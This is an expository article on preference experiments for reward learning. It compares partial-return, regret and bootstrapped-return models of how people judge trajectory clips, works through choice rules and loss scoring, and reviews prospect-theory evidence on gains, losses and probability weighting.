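# Experiments on how people form preferences over outcomes and trajectories

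## What a preference experiment measures

In a preference experiment, people compare options and a researcher infers from their answers what they were responding to. Psychologists and economists have long run such studies with gambles, goods and sums of money. Machine-learning researchers now run them too, because many AI systems learn from human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare samples of a system's behaviour, a program infers a scoring rule from their answers, and the system trains on that rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari game players this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their raters compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long and spent three to five seconds on each pair on average.

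The program needs an assumption about how people choose which button to press based on what they care about. If the assumption is wrong, careful and honest answers can still lead to the wrong rule. Experiments on preference formation test such assumptions.

### One trial

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) built a small game for collecting human preferences. A yellow delivery van moves one square at a time across a ten-by-ten grid. In one trial, the subject sees two short clips side by side. In the left clip, the van doubles back and then hits a sheep, and in the right clip, it hits a roadblock. The subject answers by pressing LEFT, RIGHT, SAME or CAN'T TELL.

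A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, which in the van game are the squares the van occupies and the moves it makes. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory, and each clip shows one. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each step a number for how good or bad it is. In the van game, a move on plain road earns −1 and a move on brick earns −2; a coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination earns 50, hitting a sheep earns −50, and either one ends the game. The *state value* is the total reward expected from a state onward if the van makes the best moves. A van five plain-road moves from its destination is in a state worth 46, because the first four moves earn −1 each and the fifth earns 50.

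Suppose both clips last three moves on plain road. The left one adds up to −52 and the right one to −4. Nearly everybody should pick the right-hand clip, as nearly every theory predicts, so the trial is a decent check on attention but does little to help choose between theories.

A more useful pair of clips, which Knox and colleagues offer as an illustration, shows a car moving at speed near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car starts on a collision course but escapes with a scrape. Someone who adds up only the events on screen should prefer the first clip, because nothing bad has happened in it yet. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers will prefer the second, which is a plausible guess rather than a finding.

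### Four steps to an answer

It helps to break an answer into four steps:

1. **Valuing.** The person cares about some things and not others. A reward function stands in for this.
2. **Summarising.** The person boils each segment down to an overall worth. They might add up the rewards inside it, take account of where it ends, or judge how good the driving was.
3. **Choosing.** The difference in worth becomes a choice, usually with some randomness.
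4. **Recording.** The researcher turns a button press into data.

A *preference model* is a formula for the probability that a person prefers one option to another, given a reward function. It covers summarising and choosing, but does not require that people go through these steps consciously. Some psychologists would object that people often have no settled values before they are asked.

The instructions in a preference experiment can determine how raters summarise a clip, and this can go unremarked. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to pick the clip in which better things happen and to consider only what they saw in it. For a robot arm reaching towards a target, they told raters to rank a clip in which the arm was sometimes near and sometimes far below one in which it stayed at a middling distance. The choices of raters who followed this rule reveal little about how they would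 have summarised the clips on their own.

### Why a choice cannot separate values from summaries

Two people can make the same choice even though they have different values and summarize the clips differently. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer the clip in which the car scrapes the wall to the unfinished clip. Ana cares only about damage, and scores a scrape −1 and a crash −50. She looks ahead and expects the unfinished clip to lead to a crash, so she scores it −50 and the scrape −1. Ben never looks past the end of a clip, but he hates reckless driving and scores every moment spent heading at a wall −5. He counts three such moments in the unfinished clip, for a total of −15. In the other clip he counts one, plus −1 for the scrape, for a total of −6.

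A program built on the assumption that everyone adds up rewards will infer Ben's preferences correctly. But it will wrongly infer that Ana shares his strong aversion to walls, and a car trained on that inference might avoid parking in a garage.

More questions would help distinguish Ana's preferences from Ben's. For example, a clip in which the car approaches the wall and brakes comfortably would bother Ben but not Ana. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone cannot determine a person's preferences in general, even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They split behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward function into actions, biases included. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner,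 because one possible planner always outputs the observed behaviour, whatever the reward function is.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out silly accounts like that planner. An account that reverses everything a person values, and also supposes that they choose what they value least, predicts exactly the same behaviour and is about as simple as the original. On this account, Ana loves crashes and reliably picks whatever she likes least. People reject it because of what they already assume about one another, not because of her answers. The simplicity argument is less conclusive than the one-line proof because it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity. Both results concern courses of action rather than answers to comparisons, but the same reasoning applies if summarising and choosing take the planner's place.

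### Handing subjects their values

Experimenters can get around this by fixing the values themselves, a method the economist Vernon Smith (1976) called *induced value* in *Experimental economics*. The experimenter pays subjects according to a known schedule. If two options differ only in how much money they bring, and choosing costs nothing, people should take the larger sum. A token that the experimenter will buy back for two dollars is then worth two dollars to the subject, regardless of what the subject thinks of the token itself. Because the experimenter knows how subjects value the options, any remaining pattern in their answers must come from the steps after valuing.

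Knox and colleagues taught subjects the reward values but did not base their pay on them. Subjects steered a van around practice maps, saw every reward in dollars, and learned that the goal was to maximise the van's financial outcome. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Each subject received a flat five dollars, so favouring a route with heavy losses did not reduce their pay. The experiment does not show whether real stakes would have changed the answers.

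Teaching participants the rules can also fail. Of the 143 participants, 58 did too badly on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 preferred, at least once, a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. The researchers dropped both groups, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. Excluding people who fail a quiz is standard practice, but excluding them for preferring the sheep clips is a bit more problematic because it selects subjects based on the answers under study. It probably makes all the sensible models look better by about the same amount, since none of them favours hitting a sheep.

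The larger drawback of induced value is that it shows how people apply values someone else has assigned. They may not treat their own likes and dislikes the same way, and raters in ordinary RLHF work are given no such values. The experimenter's control is also incomplete. Knox and colleagues designed the map so that bad moves are easy to spot but the best move is usually hard to find, so the experimenter knows the true state values but not what the subject believes them to be.

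### From worth to choice

Most preference models use the same *choice rule*, the logistic formula. Write u(A) for the worth a person gives to option A after summarising it, and u(B) for the worth of B. Then

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If A is worth −3 and B is worth −4, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability of choosing A is 1/1.37, or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal worth gives 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of who will win.

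Only the difference in reward matters, so options worth 103 and 102 produce the same 73%. The unit also matters, because doubling every reward turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and makes the same person look more decisive. Knox and colleagues therefore fitted a scaling factor to each model before comparing how well the models predicted the answers.

Taken at face value, the formula predicts almost no mistakes. The van and the sheep in the opening trial are 48 points apart, which puts the chance of a wrong answer below one in a hundred billion billion. Yet 35 of the 85 people who passed the quiz in the van study chose a sheep collision at least once. People get distracted or select the wrong option by accident, and some pass a quiz without fully understanding the game. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so no predicted probability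 can exceed 95%. They did not explain how they chose 10%. Testing whether human choices follow a logistic curve at all requires experiments on the choice rule itself.

### Recording and scoring the answers

Christiano and colleagues recorded a clear preference as full weight on one clip and a tie as half on each, and they discarded every "can't tell". Later work with language models often starts with more detailed answers. Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, describes five-point scales that run from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle, and eight-point scales that allow no tie. In the eight-point case and others, developers still reduced each answer to a win or loss before training on it, so a slight preference counted the same as a strong one. Lambert adds that researchers have not studied well how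 small changes to the interface affect its users.

Researchers measure how well a preference model fits the recorded answers by computing its *cross-entropy loss*. For each answer, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the option the person chose, then average over all the answers. A lower loss means a better fit. If the model assigned 73% to one of two options, the loss for that answer is 0.31 if the person chose that option and 1.31 if they chose the other. Confident mistakes produce a large loss, such as 4.6 when the model assigned 1% to the chosen option.

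A model that gives each of two answers a 50% chance has a log loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, whatever people answer. This is the baseline for a model with no information about people's preferences, and a model that is often confidently wrong can have a higher loss.

A loss of zero is unrealistic, however, because people's choices are partly random. If people choose the better option 73% of the time in every pair, even a perfect model of them will have an average loss of 0.58. Ties raise this minimum further, since any model's loss is at least 0.69 on an answer stored as half and half. On the van data, Knox and colleagues report a loss of 0.62 for a model that adds up rewards and 0.57 for one based on the quality of decisions. These losses mean that the models assigned average probabilities (geometric means) of about 54% and 57% to people's answers, compared with 50% for the coin. Those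 margins are modest, and we can't tell how much the models could have improved without knowing how random the subjects' choices were.

### Describing, judging and changing choices

Researchers use preference models for three purposes, and evidence that is useful for one may be irrelevant to another. An experiment might, for example, pair a clip of someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins with a clip of someone who sensibly keeps the money.

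A *descriptive* study measures which clip people in fact prefer. The evidence is their answers, and cross-entropy loss is a reasonable way to score predictions of those answers.

A *normative* analysis evaluates which clip people ought to prefer, so it needs a standard. Knox and colleagues use an unusual one, judging each way of answering by how much a learning program could infer from it about the reward function behind the answers. Because this standard measures usefulness to the program, a person could fail it without being foolish. Much of the work here consists of proofs and simulations, with no human subjects.

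*Prescriptive* work tries to change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues start from the question "Which path do you prefer?" and test whether training, extra information or different wording brings people's answers closer to a model picked in advance. They argue that even with a perfect description of how people choose, a developer might want people to answer in some other way that makes the learning problem easier or gives better guarantees.

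Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they leave the reward function alone and change only how people use it, though this sounds uncomfortably like telling people what to want. In terms of the four steps, they claim to change the summary and not the values. Answers alone cannot support that claim, for the reason Ana and Ben illustrate, but the experimenters can defend it because they taught every subject the same reward function beforehand. In ordinary RLHF nobody knows the rater's reward function, so a change in wording that shifts the answers might have changed either the summary or the values.

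## Preferences from summed reward or from decision quality

Researchers who train systems on human comparisons have proposed several ways in which people might boil a segment down to an overall worth. Four of these accounts start from a reward function and use the same logistic choice rule, so they differ only in the number that goes into the rule. People might add up the rewards on screen, judge the quality of the decisions, judge how far the segment improved the agent's prospects, or add the rewards on screen to whatever they expect to happen next. (The *agent* is whatever does the acting, such as the van.)

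### Adding up the rewards

On the simplest account, people add up the rewards inside the clip. The sum is the segment's *partial return*, "partial" because it covers only a piece of the trajectory. For a segment with rewards r₁ to rₙ,

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Christiano and colleagues built their system on this formula, and most later work on RLHF has kept it. They did not discount rewards that come later in a clip, so they in effect assumed that people don't care when in the clip something happens. That assumption seems harmless for clips of one or two seconds.

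Under the summed-reward formula, a rater doesn't need to know what happens after the clip or what the best move would have been. A program can test a candidate reward function by adding up a few numbers, without working out how to play the game.

Assuming that people prefer the clip with more summed reward has also produced systems that work. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for Christiano and colleagues to nearly match ordinary training on the true reward. They also tested a simulated rater, a program that always picked the clip with more true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour to answer, and nobody had to write a reward function for the task. The Atari results were more mixed. In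 Qbert, the system trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

The assumption is good enough to train with, at least on tasks like these, but one of the Atari games suggests that people don't really add up rewards. In the racing game Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars, and a program that starts by moving at random rarely manages it. Christiano and colleagues noticed that their raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. Someone who only counted overtakings would be indifferent between two clips without any. The system trained on the raters' answers outperformed a standard algorithm that had access to the game's real score. As with Ana and Ben, we can't tell from the answers whether the raters were looking ahead or valued closing the gap for its own sake, and the researchers reported the tendency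 without measuring it.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) cites other results from the same experiments as a sign that people anticipate future rewards. With 1,400 comparisons from the simulated rater, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward functions gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. But the simulated rater had no foresight, so any anticipation in the learned rewards must have come from the learning program. The Enduro result is better evidence about people, though it is anecdotal.

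### Judging the decisions

Partial return can't distinguish between clips from the middle of a game like chess, where nothing earns a reward until somebody wins. The rewards in each clip sum to zero, so the account predicts that people will choose a clever sacrifice and a blunder that loses the queen equally often. Races against the clock have the same problem. If every step gives a reward of -1, any two clips of equal length tie unless one of them reaches the goal.

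Knox and colleagues propose that people judge decisions instead. They define the *regret* of a segment as the expected reward that its decisions give up compared with the best decisions. It is a technical term and has nothing to do with feeling sorry. Write V(s) for the value of a state s, and Q(s, a) for the total reward expected from taking action a in that state and making the best moves from then on. For the best action, Q equals V. For a worse action, Q falls short of V, and regret adds up the shortfalls:

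regret = the sum, over all steps in the segment, of V(s) − Q(s, a)

The choice rule uses negative regret as the value of a segment. A segment with only optimal moves has zero regret, so it has the highest possible value.

If chance plays no part, the sum becomes much simpler. Q is then just the reward for the step plus the value of the next state. Each intermediate state value enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel, leaving

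regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

Regret is what the agent could have earned from the start, minus the sum of what it has earned so far and what it can still earn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later showed this quantity to people playing the van game and called it the "opportunity cost" of a route.

The case for regret is that it gives partial credit for good decisions. It distinguishes the sacrifice from the blunder long before the game ends, and it rates the car that escapes a crash with a scrape as the better driven one. It also matches how people judge others at work, where a manager who sees only ten minutes of a long job can still tell whether somebody is doing it properly.

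### A detour for a coin

The accounts can differ even for a simple journey. Suppose the van again starts five plain-road moves from its destination, in a state worth 46.

In segment A, the van makes two moves towards the destination, for a partial return of −2. It is now three moves away, in a state worth 48. The start was worth 46, and −2 + 48 = 46, so the regret is 0.

In segment B, the van makes two moves away from the destination and ends on a coin worth 1. The first move earns −1 and the second earns −1 + 1 = 0, for a partial return of −1. The van is now seven moves away, in a state worth 44, so the partial return plus the value of the end state is −1 + 44 = 43. The starting state was worth 46, so the regret is 46 − 43 = 3. Each wrong move adds 2 to the regret, 1 for the move itself and 1 for undoing it, and the coin reduces the total from 4 to 3.

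The partial returns are −2 for A and −1 for B, so the partial-return account predicts that people choose A only 27% of the time. The regrets are 0 for A and 3 for B, so the regret account predicts 95%. Halving every reward, which models a less decisive person, changes these predictions to 38% and 82%. No rescaling makes the two accounts agree about which clip most people prefer, so pairs like this one are useful in experiments.

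Most readers will probably side with regret here, since a delivery van shouldn't take a detour for a coin that doesn't make up for the extra moves. Regret is less convincing for other pairs. Suppose one van makes the last two moves of its journey and collects the 50, while another makes two correct moves in a distant corner of the map. Neither van made a mistake, so both have a regret of 0 and the account predicts an even split. Partial return favors the first van, 49 to −2, and people may well prefer it too because they see the parcel arrive.

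### Adding luck

Perhaps people care less about who drove well than about how things are going. A fleet owner who looks in on two vans halfway through the day wants to know what each has earned and how well placed it is to earn more. Whether the driver deserves the credit matters less. *Change in expected return* captures this attitude:

change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

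If chance plays no part, this equals minus the regret, so A and B again score 0 and −3. Knox and colleagues collected their human answers on a map without chance, so their van data cannot distinguish the two accounts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat them as distinct because they give different scores when chance is involved.

Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a gamble. An agent can take a bet that pays 11 or −10 with equal probability, or play safe and get 0. Nothing happens afterwards. The bet is worth 0.5 on average, so taking it is the best decision and the starting state is worth 0.5. One clip shows the agent betting and losing 10, and the other shows it playing safe.

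Regret ignores how the bet turned out. Betting was the best decision, so the losing clip has a regret of 0, and the safe clip has a regret of 0.5. Partial return gives −10 for the losing clip and 0 for the safe one. Change in expected return gives −10 − 0.5 = −10.5 for the losing clip and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for the safe one. Putting these numbers through the choice rule, and doing the same for a clip in which the agent bets and wins, gives the following predictions:

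| Account | Chance of preferring a lost bet to playing safe | Chance of preferring a won bet to playing safe |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |
| Change in expected return | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |
| Regret | 62% | 62% |

The change in expected return equals minus the regret plus the luck in the segment. In the losing clip, the agent made a decision worth 0.5 and ended up with −10, so its luck was −10.5. In the winning clip, its luck was +10.5.

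Suppose the winning payout drops from 11 to 9. The bet is now worth −0.5 on average, so playing safe is the best decision. The regret account predicts that 62% of people will prefer the safe clip to one in which the agent bets and wins 9. The other two accounts still predict that nearly everybody will prefer the win.

An even stranger prediction of the regret model is that people should be indifferent between two clips of the same bet, one won and one lost, because the decision is identical. That is reasonable if they are judging who decided better, but it seems wrong as a prediction of which clip they would prefer, because most people like winning more than losing. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decision or outcome, and that training or the interface can influence which they use. They also note that when people judge by outcome, the simplified formula with its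 start and end values should fit better than regret itself.

Both kinds of answer might be useful to a program, because each can show something that doesn't follow from the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that answers based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Going by the person's own estimates

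Regret and change in expected return both rely on true state values, and nobody has a table of those in their head. Marklund and Van Roy replace them with the person's own estimate of the reward still to come, V̂, which may be wrong:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V̂(end)

In reinforcement learning, a "bootstrapped" sum is one completed with an estimate. With accurate estimates, the bootstrapped returns in the coin example are 46 for A and 43 for B, so the predicted probability of preferring A is again 95%.

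Suppose a rater wrongly thinks that a short cut next to the coin leads to the destination in two moves. To this rater, the end of segment B is worth 49, so B scores −1 + 49 = 48 against 46 for A, and the chance of choosing A falls to 12%. A program that assumes the regret account and uses a correct map, with no short cut, can't attribute this answer to the rater's mistake about the map. It will tend to infer that the rater values something near the coin, and it might send vans there.

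Marklund and Van Roy make the same argument with a robot that searches a grid for treasure and a person who thinks that the robot reappears on the right when it leaves the grid on the left. In their chess example, a rater may well prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen, but only because the loss makes a win more likely. A program should learn that the rater wants to win, not that the rater values capturing queens for its own sake.

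A program can distinguish a valued event from a promising position because the two enter the formula differently. The reward for a square counts whenever the van passes through it, while V̂ counts only for the square where the clip ends. If a rater likes clips that end with the van beside the coin but shows no interest in clips where the van passes through that same square, the rater is responding to what they expect to happen next.

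This account also leaves out the value of the starting state. That makes no difference if both clips start in the same place, because the starting value cancels, but it matters a great deal if they don't. Suppose one van starts three moves from its destination, moves one step away and then returns to where it started, while another starts eight moves away and makes two correct moves. Both have a partial return of −2. The first van ends in a state worth 48 and the second in a state worth 45. With accurate estimates, their bootstrapped returns are 46 and 43, so 95% of people should prefer the first van. Their regrets are 2 and 0, so if people judge by regret, 88% should prefer the second. An experiment can test whether people give an agent credit for a good position it merely started in.

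Knox and colleagues had considered a similar formula in an appendix, with true state values in place of estimates, because they found it plausible that people ignore where a clip starts. They also gave a more general formula, a weighted sum of the start value, the partial return and the end value. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give partial return; 0, 1 and 1 give the version that ignores the start; and −1, 1 and 1 give change in expected return. Researchers can fit the weights to people's answers instead of choosing between the accounts beforehand.

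Marklund and Van Roy support their account with a theorem that rests on two assumptions. First, some reward function captures what the person wants from the whole future. Second, the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and they imagine every future unfolding by the same rules. Given these assumptions, a reward function and a set of value estimates can reproduce the person's preferences between clips. Any reward function that does so also ranks whole futures as the person does, however mistaken the person's beliefs are.

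The second assumption limits the theorem by requiring the person to believe that a clip has only a temporary effect on what happens afterward. Someone who thinks a robot can permanently break a vase that would otherwise stay whole forever does not meet this condition. Many of the things people most want robots to avoid are permanent in the same way.

Learning rewards under this account has also taken many comparisons, at least in simulation. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew where the walls were, and the other thought the robot could pass through them. The program recovered nearly the same reward function from both, as the theorem suggests, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward scale. The whole human dataset from the van study contains 1,812. These figures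 aren't quite comparable, because the grid program had to learn a separate number for every square, while the van program had only six weights to learn. The simulation also left out all pairs of clips that end in the same place, which make learning faster because V̂ cancels. Larger value estimates slowed learning considerably.

If V̂ is 0 everywhere, the bootstrapped return is just the partial return, so a program that assumes people judge by bootstrapped return can also learn from people who only add up rewards. But because V̂ can be anything, the account is compatible with almost any preference about where a clip ends. An experimenter could try to refute it by showing people clips that end in the same state. If the account is right, people should judge these clips by partial return alone, regardless of where the clips started or how skilfully the agent drove.

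### What the person has to know

To judge a clip by its partial return, a rater must notice each event, add it up, and disregard everything else. Somebody watching a car speed towards a wall must judge the clip as if the crash were not about to happen. People may find that harder than looking ahead, even though partial return seems like the least demanding account.

The regret model assumes that raters can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic for less expert raters, and compare it to the common assumption in work on learning from demonstrations that people can show a machine nearly the best way to do a task. Marklund and Van Roy object that people build AI systems partly to make decisions that people are bad at making. In such cases, nobody can expect the rater to recognise the best action.

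One can reply that raters don't have to calculate anything, but this only works if their errors come from ignorance rather than false beliefs. A weak chess player can see that leaving a queen undefended is a blunder without knowing the best move. If raters are merely unsure about finer distinctions, their errors will look like the random noise that the choice rule already allows for. But the rater who believes in the short cut gets the same kind of question wrong in the same direction every time, and more answers from that rater won't cancel the error out.

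Change in expected return requires raters to judge positions rather than moves. People can often tell that one side is winning without knowing what it should do next. But the true value of a position depends on the best play that could follow, so a rater who misjudges the best play will tend to misjudge the position too. Bootstrapped return requires the rater's estimates to be stable, but not correct. A rater who learns how the game works while answering questions has a different V̂ by the end of the session. The estimate may also depend on how capable the rater thinks the agent is.

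Regret is also harder to compute than partial return. To calculate it, a program has to find the best behaviour under every reward function it considers, and each small adjustment to the reward function can change that behaviour. Knox and colleagues avoided repeating this search by preparing a set of ways to drive the van in advance and estimating state values from those. This was still slower than adding up rewards, and they expect it to be harder in complicated settings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a later method, contrastive preference learning, that assumes regret but learns how to behave directly from the comparisons, without calculating state values. They also grant that partial return remains appealing because it is simpler and so much existing research uses it.

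The practical success of partial return may be compatible with people judging by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up by members of the same group, puts both accounts into a single formula. Each step in a segment gets a number, and the difference between the two segments' sums goes into the logistic rule. The number is the step's reward if people judge by partial return, or the *advantage* of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), if they judge by regret. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other.

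When a program fits one number to each step, the fit doesn't show whether those numbers are rewards or measures of regret. Suppose people judge the van by regret, but the program treats the numbers it learns as rewards. Each move towards the destination will then appear to earn 0, the first move of the detour −2, and the move onto the coin −1. These are not the true rewards, but if the program has learned them accurately, a van that maximises them will still drive straight to its destination. A working system is therefore weak evidence about whether the people who trained it judged by summed reward or by regret.

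### A single reply from a chatbot

Developers of chatbots usually show a rater one prompt and two replies and ask which reply is better. They treat each reply as a single action, so each segment is one step long. Under the usual assumptions, all four accounts then make the same prediction.

Suppose the best possible reply to a prompt is worth 5, and the two replies on offer are worth 3 and 1, which are also their partial returns. Nothing follows a reply, so the end value is 0. The changes in expected return are 3 − 5 = −2 and 1 − 5 = −4, and the regrets are 2 and 4. If the rater also expects nothing to follow, the bootstrapped returns are 3 and 1. The two replies differ by 2 on every measure, so each account predicts that people choose the better reply 88% of the time. Knox and colleagues give the general conditions under which regret reduces to partial return. Both segments must start in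 the same state and reach an end after which no more reward is possible, and chance must not affect what happens after an action.

The condition that nothing follows often fails in real conversations. Suppose someone asks for help with a tax form. One reply gives generic advice worth 2 and ends the matter. The other asks which country the person lives in, which is worth nothing in itself but leads to advice worth 5. Partial return predicts that 88% of raters choose the generic advice. The generic advice has a regret of 3 and the question has a regret of 0, so the regret account predicts that 95% choose the question. Change in expected return also predicts 95%, as does bootstrapped return if the rater foresees the better advice. As far as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues know, developers have not yet widely used comparisons of whole multi-turn conversations in training.

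Raters can think ahead even when the developer's formula treats the reply as the end of the conversation. If a rater picks the question about countries because of the advice it should lead to, the program will treat the choice as a sign that the rater enjoys being asked questions.

The score that a program learns from such answers also means something different under each account. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that one can derive the standard method of fine-tuning language models with human feedback from either partial return or regret. To derive it from partial return, one has to set the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count, to zero, so that nothing after the current reply counts. They consider that choice arbitrary. If the score is an advantage, it already takes the rest of the conversation into account, and a chatbot can pick the reply with the highest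 score. If it is a reward, picking the highest-scoring reply is right only when nothing later matters. Raters who compare single replies could give the same answers under either account, so collecting more of those answers won't show which account is true of them.

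## Preferences from gains and losses against a reference point

The four accounts of how people judge a clip treat gains and losses alike, so a reward of −10 counts as much against a clip as +10 counts for it. When outcomes depend on chance, regret and state values also weight each outcome by its true probability. Psychologists and economists have tested both assumptions since the 1950s, mostly by asking people to choose between gambles for money. These gambles are far simpler than a clip of a van, and subjects read the possible payoffs and odds, so the experimenter knows what information they have.

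### Expected utility and the Allais choices

The older theory is *expected utility*. It gives each outcome x a utility u(x), and it values a gamble at the average of those utilities, weighted by probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

In expected utility theory, utility need not be proportional to money. Someone who cares less about a second thousand dollars than about the first will turn down some bets that make money on average. But the theory weights the utility of each outcome by its actual probability, which leads to the testable prediction that removing a component shared by two gambles should not change which one a person prefers.

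In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which people tend to break this rule. Kahneman and Tversky put a version to 72 people in *Prospect Theory* (1979), with hypothetical payoffs in Israeli pounds:

| Choice | Option | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| First | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| Second | 34% chance of 2,400 | 17% |
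| Second | 33% chance of 2,500 | 83% |

The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options. No utility function allows someone to take the certain 2,400 in the first choice and the 33% chance of 2,500 in the second. If u(0) = 0, taking the certain 2,400 requires 0.34 × u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u(2,500), and taking the 33% chance requires the reverse.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, found the same pattern among 156 money managers, who faced a similar pair of choices with payoffs that depended on the next day's move in the Dow Jones. In the first choice, 68% took a sure $25,000, and in the second, 77% took the option with the larger prize. Because 53% of the managers made both of these inconsistent choices, the pattern does not come only from combining different people's answers.

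### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, *prospect theory*, changes the formula in two places. People value gains and losses relative to a *reference point*, which is often what they have now, and they replace each probability with a decision weight. In the 1992 version, with the median values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the value of a gain or loss x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

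The exponent 0.88 makes each extra dollar matter slightly less than the last. The multiplier 2.25, usually written λ, stands for *loss aversion*: a loss weighs more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. The decision weight for a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With several possible gains, the formula applies to the chance of doing at least that well, and each outcome gets the difference between two neighbouring weights.

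The bet from the discussion of regret pays 11 or −10 with equal probability, and an agent that maximises reward should accept it. Prospect theory values the gain at 11^0.88, or 8.25, and the loss at −2.25 × 10^0.88, or −17.07. It weights a 50% chance at 0.42 for the gain and 0.45 for the loss. The bet is therefore worth 0.42 × 8.25 − 0.45 × 17.07, or about −4.3. Refusing is worth 0, so the theory predicts that most people will refuse. With these parameters, the prize would have to rise to about 27 for the bet to become acceptable.

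A rater who was loss averse about an agent's winnings would think the agent that played safe had made the better decision. The regret account predicts the opposite from the true rewards. Most of these experiments concern the subject's own money, so they leave open whether people are also loss averse when judging a van's gains and losses.

The weighting function accounts for the Allais choices. It gives a 99% chance of a gain a weight of 0.91, so raising the chance to 100% adds nearly 0.09 to the weight. Raising it from 33% to 34% adds only about 0.005. People will therefore give up a chance at the extra 100 pounds to remove a 1% risk of getting nothing, but not to raise their chance of winning from 33% to 34%.

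The same function raises small probabilities, with 1% counting as about 5.5%. Combined with the value function, this predicts that people should gamble on unlikely gains and likely losses, and play safe otherwise. Tversky and Kahneman tested the prediction on 25 graduate students, who received a flat $25 whatever they chose. These are the shares of risk-seeking choices:

| | Probability of 10% or less | Probability of 50% or more |
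|---|---|---|
| Gains | 78% | 10% |
| Losses | 20% | 87% |

The full pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students. Their median valuation of a 1% chance of $200 was $10, five times its average payout.

The most direct evidence for a reference point comes from a few extra questions to the same students. One gamble offered even chances of losing $20 or winning $50, and the students said how large the prize would have to be to make up for raising the possible loss to $50. The median answer was $112, so $30 of extra loss required $62 of extra gain. When both payoffs were gains, $50 or $120, cutting the lower one by $30 required only $29 more on the higher one. Someone who thinks in terms of total wealth would have no reason to treat the two $30 cuts so differently.

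Clips of behaviour have no obvious reference point. A clip in which the van spends 3 is a loss to a subject who starts from nothing, but a gain to one who expected it to spend 5. Prospect theory does not specify which reference point the subject uses, so a preference model based on it would have to assume one. Because the reference point is not fixed, experiments on framing can change it through wording alone.

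### Estimating the parameters

Tversky and Kahneman inferred the cash value of each gamble from students' choices instead of asking them to name a price. A computer showed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount, then did the same with seven more closely spaced amounts. The researchers took the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest rejected as the gamble's cash value, and fitted the curves to these values separately for each student. The answers were noisy despite this care. When the same gamble came up in a later session, the two cash values correlated at only 0.55 on average.

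Most later studies fit the choices directly, many with the logistic choice rule. *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making*, for example, multiplies a gamble's worth, V, by a factor c before putting it into the rule. The factor measures how consistently a person follows their own valuation, and at c = 0 they answer at random. The researcher chooses the values of λ, c and the other parameters that make the recorded answers most probable, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy loss.

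If every gamble in the experiment involves only losses, λ multiplies everything in V. The choice rule then multiplies V by c, so the data depend only on the product λc. No number of answers can distinguish a person with λ = 2 and c = 0.5, who is loss averse and erratic, from a person with λ = 1 and c = 1, who is neither.

Adding gains to the experiment fixes the value of c if people are equally consistent about gains and losses. If they are more consistent when they might lose something, the difference will appear as loss aversion in the fit. For this reason, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares the choices of 360 Americans with those of language models, drops λ from its main model and estimates separate consistency parameters for gains and losses. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* instead keeps loss aversion and allows different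 amounts of noise for gains, losses and mixed gambles.

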